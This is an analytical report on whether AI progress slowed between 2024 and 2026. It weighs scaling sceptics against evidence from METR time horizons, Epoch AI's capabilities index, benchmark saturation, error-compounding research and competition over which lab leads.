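The labs' chief executives disagreed with the gloomier conclusions. Altman replied, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, said he saw no evidence of progress levelling off, though it could stop at any time. He called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. Marcus had described them similarly in 2022, as observations that might not hold forever. Google's AI division said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. None of these replies included results for the models in question.

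Altman told Reddit users that autumn that OpenAI couldn't release as many models in parallel as it wanted, and that agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, would feel like the next giant breakthrough. So OpenAI was changing direction, whether or not it thought scaling had hit a limit. The Batch's editors thought that the scaling curves might be flattening while progress as a whole was not slowing.

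### Sutskever on the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". This was surprising because he had championed larger pretraining runs at OpenAI, which he co-founded and left in 2024 to start his own lab, Safe Superintelligence. Lovely cautions that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals and so stood to gain if people believed him. Executives at the richer labs had the opposite incentive, because they needed investors to expect continued improvement.

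A month later, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Sutskever argued that pretraining "as we know it" would end because computing power keeps growing but data does not, since "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). His argument is about the supply of data, and it could be true even if each new page of text still helped as much as before. Sutskever also suggested ways around the shortage, such as models that generate new training data or compare several answers before choosing one, and he ended the talk by predicting superintelligence.

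In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said pretraining had suited companies because it was a low-risk investment, since adding compute and data would improve the model. But he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought labs would have to look for new ideas again. He acknowledged that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for Gemini.

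Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student does well after 100 hours, and most of us would expect the second to have the better career. On this view, more post-training makes models more like the first student. Sutskever's forecast was still much less bleak than headlines about a plateau suggested. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", while still improving and earning their makers enormous revenue.

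### Behemoth, Grok 3 and GPT-5

Meta postponed the release of Llama 4 Behemoth from April 2025 to June, and then to the autumn or later. It was a very large model, with 288 billion parameters active at a time, according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it significantly (reproduced in Dow Jones, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). Some staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to release, even though Meta had publicly claimed it beat OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models on some tests. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs".

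Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, also took the delay as a sign that engineers were reaching the limits of the current approach. But a badly run project could also explain the delay. The Journal reported that Meta's executives blamed the team that built Llama 4, and that 11 of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama paper had left the company. Behemoth is therefore weaker evidence about scale than Claude 3.5 Opus, which came from a lab whose other models were doing well.

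Newport also cites Grok 3, which xAI pretrained on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with many times the computing power reportedly used for GPT-4. When it did not beat its competitors by much, xAI turned to post-training for Grok 4. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. In this analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but developers then turned to tuning, which Newport argues cannot produce another improvement that large.

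GPT-5 seemed to many people to confirm that returns were diminishing. Altman called it a "major upgrade" and a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. For *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, an article for the news site Puck, Krietzberg asked two computer scientists for their first impressions. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology said that improvements were slowing down. John Licato of the University of South Florida said, "This is GPT-4.2." He thought the model would disappoint people mainly because of the big version number, and that it was normal for science to advance through many minor changes.

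GPT-5 did not lead on every benchmark. According to figures in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, Grok 4 still led clearly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and narrowly on Humanity's Last Exam, 44% to 42%. That article argued that the main novelty was the router, and speculated that GPT-5's reasoning mode was just older models made to work harder. Newport notes in a summary on his website that within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Their preference is a reason to doubt that GPT-5 was better for every purpose, but people could prefer GPT-4o's company or style even if GPT-5 was far more capable, as it was on the ECI.

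Newport granted that GPT-5 wrote better code and more natural prose, but he found these gains narrow, more like a software update than the broad expansion of abilities that came with GPT-4, which was obvious without a bar chart. He also questioned whether reasoning benchmarks measure what companies claim. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

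GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, however, because it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Newport understood that it was mostly a product of post-training, and took this as a sign that OpenAI had given up on larger pretraining runs because they were no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI's explanation was that post-training had become a more efficient way to improve models, which could be true even if pretraining still worked as well as before. The sceptical case depends heavily on which explanation is right, and GPT-5's reception can't show which one is.

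### Slower scaling and the limits of language models

Much of the public argument conflated the claim that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements with the claim that language models will never reach AGI however they are trained. Lovely was careful to make only the first claim. He thought reasoning models like o1 might still lead to the automation of remote work, unless they also hit a plateau or became too expensive. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed that each equal improvement required multiplying the amount of computation, so o1's returns were diminishing too.

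Marcus makes both claims. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, he believes that building AGI means starting over. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. The Edinburgh article tends towards the same view. Sutskever is harder to classify because he thinks today's methods will fall short of a system that learns like a person, but has no doubt that someone will build one, probably within 5 to 20 years.

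A larger model that disappoints its developers supports the claim about scaling, but it is weak evidence about what language models could do with different training. If a reasoning model does much better than its predecessor, that counts against a general slowdown, but Marcus can accept the result and still think that AGI needs something else.

### What the sceptics predicted

Lovely predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of language models would improve on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. If he meant the next large pretraining run, the reports on Orion supported his prediction. In the same thread, he listed what might follow if deep learning stalled, including a collapse in AI investment. But investment kept growing, and Meta alone planned up to $72 billion of capital spending in 2025.

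Lee expected labs to keep getting disappointing results as they scaled up. Behemoth and Grok 3 fit that forecast in 2025, but 2026 does not seem to. METR calculated in November 2026 that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early that year than from 2022 through 2025.

Newport's argument was more cautious than his title. He wrote that if the sceptics were right, AI tools would make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. A few fields, such as programming and academia, would change dramatically, but there would perhaps be no massive disruption of the job market. He was right to single out programming, but the prediction of gradual advances has already failed on the available measures. The top ECI score rose by about 19 points in the eleven months to November 2026, after rising 29 points in the previous 33 months.

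In April 2024 Marcus warned of a market correction in which OpenAI's $86 billion valuation might come to look like that of WeWork, the office-rental company whose value collapsed in 2019. By the time of the Centre's podcast, OpenAI was worth $500 billion. In 2025 Marcus told Newport that generative AI was a $50 billion market, "maybe a hundred", and the technology analyst Ed Zitron also put it at $50 billion rather than a trillion.

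Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He claims more success with his 2023 warning that OpenAI would lose its lead and that labs using similar methods would end up in price wars. His case in November 2026 is mostly about profits and reliability, and he barely mentions benchmark curves. In *Game over, man?* (2026), written three days later, he argued that the bubble had popped, partly because Nvidia would stop financing other AI companies now that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later, NPR reported.

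Marcus (2026) wrote on X in May that he saw "absolute vindication" in labs surrounding their models with symbolic tools and harnesses, the software that lets a model run programs and check its work. He has a point, since recent gains did not come from pretraining alone. But this also makes his older forecast hard to test, because improvements in the added software could mask a plateau in the language models themselves.

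On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, after months of work with Claude. In 2024 Marcus had been asking whether language models would ever be ready for prime time. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that the proof had needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and said that AGI had not arrived.

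## The case that progress continued in smaller, more frequent steps

GPT-5 was a very large improvement on the original GPT-4, but it looked like a modest one to the many reviewers who compared it with models only a few months old. Observers who thought progress had continued argued that the labs had released this improvement in stages, so their customers already had most of it by August 2025. They also thought that test scores understated recent progress. A small rise in accuracy can let a model finish much longer tasks, and models were already scoring close to the maximum on many older tests.

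### What users had seen before GPT-5

The fullest version of the argument that progress came in instalments is Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article written soon after the launch. People remember GPT-4 as a sudden leap partly because the model they had used before it was well behind OpenAI's best. In late 2022, OpenAI already had GPT-4, but it launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a far less capable model that refined methods the company had released nearly a year earlier. ChatGPT's users got GPT-4 less than four months later. From then on, labs released models almost as soon as they had trained them.

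METR originally estimated a time horizon of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, so early ChatGPT users saw a ninefold increase at once. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) lists the original estimates for later models as 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 94 for o3 and 138 for GPT-5. A customer who moved from o3 to GPT-5 gained less than 50%, although the total increase from the original GPT-4 was 25-fold.

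OpenAI's choice of names made the step to GPT-5 look even smaller. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for o3, which it announced in December 2024 with double-digit gains on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* described GPT-5 as a consolidation of features that OpenAI had added since GPT-4, such as web search, reasoning and image generation. GPT-5 was a large advance only when compared with what GPT-4 could do in 2023.

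This doesn't explain why people who had stayed with GPT-4o were disappointed, since they had skipped the models in between. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz offers other reasons: the router was broken at launch, and many people judged the fast model when they should have judged the reasoning one. According to the Center for AI Safety, the fast model was just an updated GPT-4o. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, so someone who used ChatGPT to draft letters had little chance to notice a longer time horizon.

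Epoch AI wrote in its December 2025 review, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, that more frequent releases explained the disappointment better than a slowdown did. But whether progress had slowed depends on how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4 and how long OpenAI took to make that improvement.

### Two generations compared

Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. It couldn't use the same tests for both because by 2025 models scored close to 100% on most of the tests where GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score. For each period it chose benchmarks that AI researchers cited widely at the time, especially ones on which the older model had scored poorly. For the later period these included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set) and a mock version of AIME, an American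 school mathematics contest.

Epoch AI found large gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scored 42 percentage points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and 67 points higher on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME. On a set of maths problems that Obsolete calls difficult, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, and OpenAI later reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro.

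Epoch AI compared all three models using METR's time horizon, which rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete interpreted these figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, while noting that the second period was shorter. There is no slowdown after adjusting for the length of each period. The 36-fold rise is 5.2 doublings over about 33 months, or one every 6.4 months, and the 25-fold rise is 4.6 doublings over 29 months, or one every 6.2 months.

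Epoch AI called its approach naive and its choice of benchmarks subjective. It counted raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Where it lacked scores for the original GPT-4, it used a June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and an April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo for the mock AIME. Epoch AI expected this to understate GPT-5's gain, since later versions should be better. That may be wrong for the June version, which scored four points below the original on the ECI.

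In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised its horizon estimates, lowering GPT-4's to 3.5 minutes and raising GPT-5's to 214 minutes. The revised estimates give a 61-fold increase, or a doubling every 4.9 months. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3's horizon, so there is no matching figure for the earlier step, and it thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would make the increase somewhat smaller than 61-fold.

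This estimate can move too much to show which of the two steps was larger, but it does rule out the idea that GPT-5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 at software tasks. Even the closest ends of the January confidence intervals, 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 for GPT-5, differ by a factor of 17. The ECI also shows no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

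### How small gains in accuracy add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept that gains on short tests were shrinking, but argue that this is a poor guide to what models can do. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model's chance of completing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

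H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Let H be the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake. H is about 7 when the model gets 90% of steps right, 69 at 99%, and 138 at 99.5%. The rise from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can manage, though it would attract little attention on an ordinary test. When accuracy is near 100%, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. A lab that keeps doubling H will report ever smaller gains in accuracy, each about half the size of the last.

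The formula does not show that such progress will continue, because developers still have to halve the error rate each time, and that could become harder. Completing a task half the time is also a low standard. A model with 99.5% accuracy per step can complete a 138-step task in about half its attempts, but if a customer needs it to succeed 99 times in 100, the task can be only two steps long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were open ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, and all but the smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B,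 had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, although the study tested at most four sizes per family, too few to establish a trend.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% should have lasted 69 turns, so these models must have become less accurate as they went on. Their own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of previous turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. They suggest that this follows from how models learn to predict text, since the most likely continuation of text full of errors is another error. Much larger models performed well with a long record but still did worse when it contained mistakes.

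Qwen3 models that reasoned through each turn before answering did not have this problem, and were just as accurate when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns from the record also helped. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Large models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, and a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each step were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to an accuracy of 99.99% per step and Gemini's to 99.8%, a difference that a test of single additions would barely detect.

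These results probably exaggerate the practical differences between models. GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, but its horizon was less than twice as long in METR's original estimates for software tasks. A few lines of code can also add numbers without error. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Whether mistakes are independent

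The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to fail at every step and never recovers from an error. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, similarly proposed that, on METR's tasks, each model has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. This fitted the data reasonably well, but he gave it up in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate declined during a task.

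The choice of curve makes a big difference to anyone who needs a reliable model. With a constant failure rate, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 1 minute 45 seconds. With the declining rate that Hamilton found to be typical, the limit is about 6 seconds. METR's own curve, which fits slightly better than Hamilton's, gives limits about 20 times longer than his. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task models can do with 99% reliability.

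One possible reason for the declining rate is that models can do some tasks and not others. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have done so on fewer than 2% of them. When a model cannot do one step of a task, slightly better accuracy on the other steps does not help it complete the task.

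Direct tests in 2026 found that predictions of a model's success on a long task, based on its success rates on the separate parts, can be too high or too low. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked parts using online services. The models completed 20-part chains 33 percentage points more often than their success rates on the separate parts predicted. Some of this gap may come from the test's design, since a model could often finish a chain without working through every part.

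*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that, for most of its ten models, success fell faster on longer tasks than a formula assuming independent steps predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33%. But the average across all ten models fell less than the same formula predicts when applied to that average, from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones rather than 34%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found clearer signs of decline. Accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last, and models rarely recovered after an error.

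*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", so the figures of 69 and 138 steps are best treated as an illustration. There is a stronger case for the broader point that a model can take on much longer work if it makes fewer mistakes, or notices them in time, even when its scores on short questions hardly change.

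### Tests with no room left

After GPT-5 came out, Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that its improvement over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked him which benchmarks, he named MMLU and HumanEval. The table shows scores on both and on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
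|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |

GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU and 67 on HumanEval, which left later models room to improve by 14 and 33 points respectively. GPT-5 could not have matched either gain, however capable it was.

Counting failures instead of successes avoids this limit but gives conflicting results on the two tests. On HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the failure rate to a third of GPT-3's, and GPT-5 cut it to a fifth of GPT-4's, so the second step was larger. On MMLU, GPT-4 cut failures to a quarter, and GPT-5 would have had to score above 96% to do the same. These two old tests therefore can't show whether progress had slowed. On SWE-bench Verified, which had plenty of room for improvement, the score rose by 62 points.

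### Who chooses the new tests

Sceptics can reply that changing tests makes progress look greater than it is. Researchers drop a benchmark once models do well on it and adopt one where they do badly, so there is always room for another large rise in scores. A test on which models make no progress may never become popular enough to count. Epoch AI's selection rule is open to this objection because it favoured well-known tests on which the older model had scored poorly. Applying the rule to both periods made the comparison fairer but did not make the tests representative of the work people want done.

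Labs also choose which results to show. Marcus complained in *GPT-5 hot take* that OpenAI's launch presentation left out ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which Grok 4 beat GPT-5. He thought the omission made the event look like marketing rather than science.

The newer benchmarks also have faults. *The Horizon Gap* describes an audit of solutions that had passed the original SWE-bench. In about a third of them, the answer already appeared in the issue report or its comments, and nearly another third passed only because the tests were too weak. A separate study of SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of tasks, found signs that models remembered some of the answers from training. Part of the rise from 2.8% to 65% may therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

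Ho and colleagues' ECI pools many benchmarks, which makes it harder to pick only favourable ones, and it also puts GPT-5 far above GPT-4. But it can include only tests that researchers have built and run, and those may leave out work that models do badly.

Progress on a test that a sceptic chose is a better check. When Marcus brought up ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 10% on it. By late 2026 the best model scored 96%, according to Epoch AI's page on GPT-5. The labs may have worked on those puzzles specifically once they became well known, so the rise doesn't prove an equal gain in general ability. But it does show that models were improving on more than the tests their makers had picked.

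METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid having to change tests. In its original paper on the measure, METR noted that ordinary benchmarks cannot meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. By March 2026, however, the best models could do most of METR's tasks too, and the measure had begun to give odd results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the better results lowered the horizon to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper.

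## The case that competition sets the pace of releases

On the treadmill view, competition led the labs to release improvements in smaller steps. OpenAI could have saved up its improvements after GPT-4 and launched them all at once, but this view holds that waiting was too risky because customers would have left for a rival long before the launch. So each lab released what it had as soon as it could.

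Segreto writes of "Red Queen dynamics", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. He expects any lab that slows down to lose API revenue to its rivals within a quarter. Metavert's *Red Queen Effect vs Exponentials* argues that the labs' models were improving exponentially while their relative positions stayed the same, so heavy investment bought a lab only "continued relevance". This view is about when labs release models and who gains from it, and is compatible with either fast or slow progress.

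### Why a lab would not wait

Suppose two labs each improve their internal models by one ECI point a month. Lab A releases a model every two months, and Lab B releases one a year. After twelve months their released models are level, but for ten of those months Lab B's customers had the worse model, eventually by 10 points. If they could switch easily, many will have left. Lab B can protect itself by also releasing every two months, but then neither lab is ahead, and both pay for six launches a year instead of one.

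The argument assumes that customers can switch and that a rival's model is close enough in quality to be worth switching to. When Google launched Gemini 3, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff posted that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years, but that after two hours with the new model he was not going back, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Developers can sometimes switch by changing the address to which their software sends requests. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's new model on launch day with a command that works with any service whose API follows OpenAI's format.

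Labs also had to impress investors and their own staff. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was burning through cash, counting on raising another $100 billion, and in need of continued growth in subscription revenue. Dozens of its top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. A lab that seems to be losing may find it harder to raise money and keep people, and press coverage adds to the pressure by treating each launch as news about who is winning. Kahn (2025) covered GPT-5.2, which came four months after GPT-5, under the headline *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*.

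### How long each model led

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after it through June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days. (The table of leaders given earlier implies 104, because Epoch AI's later data put the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later.)

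The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for these figures. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. The order of events favours the first. If competition had kept intensifying, leads should have kept getting shorter. Instead, they dropped sharply once, when Anthropic caught up. The three models that followed GPT-4 led for only 34 to 40 days each, and most of the leaders of 2025 led for longer.

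Epoch AI also warns that it counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. If a model had to beat the current leader by at least 2.5 points to replace it (an arbitrary threshold), the lead would have changed six times by the end of 2025 instead of thirteen. The five leaders between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro would each have lasted 96 to 122 days, about twice the median in Epoch AI's count.

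### Who held the lead

The lead mostly stayed with OpenAI. It should have moved among the labs if all of them were competing hard and none was pulling ahead. The table groups consecutive leading models from the same company, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Company in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 72 |
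| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | at least 84 |

From GPT-4's release to the end of 2025, OpenAI led on 860 of 1,023 days (84%). Even without GPT-4's first year, it led on three-quarters of the days. Five of the thirteen changes of leader were from one OpenAI model to another, such as o3-pro to GPT-5, when no rival had overtaken the company. With the 2.5-point threshold, OpenAI would have led without a break from March 2023 until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025.

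Rivals usually took months to match OpenAI. Anthropic passed GPT-4o after 38 days, but it took 104 days for another company to match o1 and 103 for GPT-5. No rival reached o3's score for 216 days, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 84. OpenAI recovered much faster when it fell behind, retaking the lead after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. On the ECI record up to the end of 2025, OpenAI appears to have stayed mostly ahead of its rivals, but only slightly. It could still have felt pressure to keep releasing models, because it would have lost its lead if it had stopped for four months.

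The ECI lead also matters less to customers than this suggests. Kahn reports that, by some figures, Anthropic had a larger share of the business market than OpenAI in late 2025, although Anthropic had not led the index for over a year. Coding had become one of the most contested uses, and Claude was especially popular with companies. A lab that led on general capability could therefore still be under pressure to release a better coding model.

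### Launches on the same day

The most visible sign of a race is that competing companies often release models close together. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, all within eleven days. DeepSeek and then OpenAI followed with releases in the first half of December. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and the next day OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models and Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1.

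However, labs that release often will sometimes launch close together by chance. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had picked their 2025 launch dates at random, two of them would have launched within two days of each other about three times. This happened three times: o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in April, a revised Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 in May, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August.

The same calculation for 2026, up to 13 August, gives about a two in five chance of at least one same-day launch among the three companies. The real chance is higher because labs rarely launch at weekends. So the same-day launches on 5 February are only weak evidence that either company timed its launch around the other's. This test would miss a lab that took several weeks to respond to a rival. The best evidence for that kind of response comes from inside OpenAI.

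### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, thirteen days after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and wanted staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had been relying on some of these projects to help it break even by 2030. OpenAI was evidently worried enough about losing customers to put off new revenue.

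OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, and GPT-5.2 Pro retook the ECI lead from Gemini 3 Pro by two points. OpenAI can't have built the model in ten days, though the timing makes it look like a rushed response to a rival. Kahn reports that outside companies had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version probably existed before the memo. Goldman adds that OpenAI promised in the memo to release, the following week, a reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests.

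Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), she said OpenAI worked on several versions at once and was proud of how fast it released models. OpenAI had reason to deny rushing, since it faced lawsuits and criticism over safety. (By July 2026, some safety testers were getting far less time with new models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).) But her account fits the dates. A lab with several versions in development can respond to pressure by releasing a nearly finished model early, perhaps by a few weeks.

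Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had also declared a code red after DeepSeek's rise early in 2025, and that he expected one or two a year "for a long time" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*). He thought it was "good to be paranoid and act quickly" when a threat might be emerging. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT in 2022. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, because the chatbot still had many problems, according to Goldman. Pichai's remark and Simo's both suggest that competition can bring a launch forward by weeks or months, but they don't show that it changed how fast either company could improve its models.

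### How close the labs came to each other

Competition forces companies to keep releasing models only if their rivals are of similar strength. By October 2024 the investor Nathan Benaich had concluded in his annual State of AI report that OpenAI's lead had largely gone. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, relays his view that companies had to compete on price because their models had become harder to tell apart. But Benaich made an exception for reasoning, where OpenAI had just released o1-preview, and over the next few months OpenAI's lead in reasoning mattered more than the narrowing gap elsewhere. The table shows each company's best ECI score to date, from the September 2026 data.

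| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | First to second | First to third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2023 | 126.2 | 121.1 | 116.9 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| End of August 2024 | 129.1 | 130.0 | 127.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 13 August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

The three companies were nearly level in the summer of 2024. OpenAI then pulled 7.5 points ahead with o1, and its rivals spent 2025 closing most of that gap. A new method can therefore open a large lead, at least for a while. The same thing happened in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2.

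Other measures can show a closer race. In October 2026, Willison noted that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study why models converge using a mathematical game in which developers divide their resources among abilities to win as many comparisons as possible. They show that diminishing returns can narrow the gaps between leading developers. Intuitively, a leader gains less from its next unit of investment than a lab that is still catching up. Narrow gaps would therefore also be expected under diminishing returns, so they aren't enough by themselves to show that competition sets the pace.

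Raman and colleagues also analysed data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, but kept their existing strengths. People's use of models also became more varied as the field grew more crowded. This suggests that models with similar overall scores are not interchangeable, and a customer may have good reasons to stay with a model that has just lost the lead.

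### Whether customers really switch

Switching models can be expensive for a business that has built software around one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that prompts, safeguards and agent workflows tie a customer to one model. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change the results, and even which model performs best, so a company may need to rewrite and retest its instructions after switching. Add-ons trained for one version of a model can also stop working well when the developer updates it, so frequent releases impose some of these costs even on customers who don't switch.

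*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers from prices that these costs are large. Users kept paying several times as much for closed models as for open ones, partly because they were also buying tools, reliable service and a company to hold responsible. Some of that premium may reflect better models. The study also notes that some American firms had moved work to Chinese models to save money.

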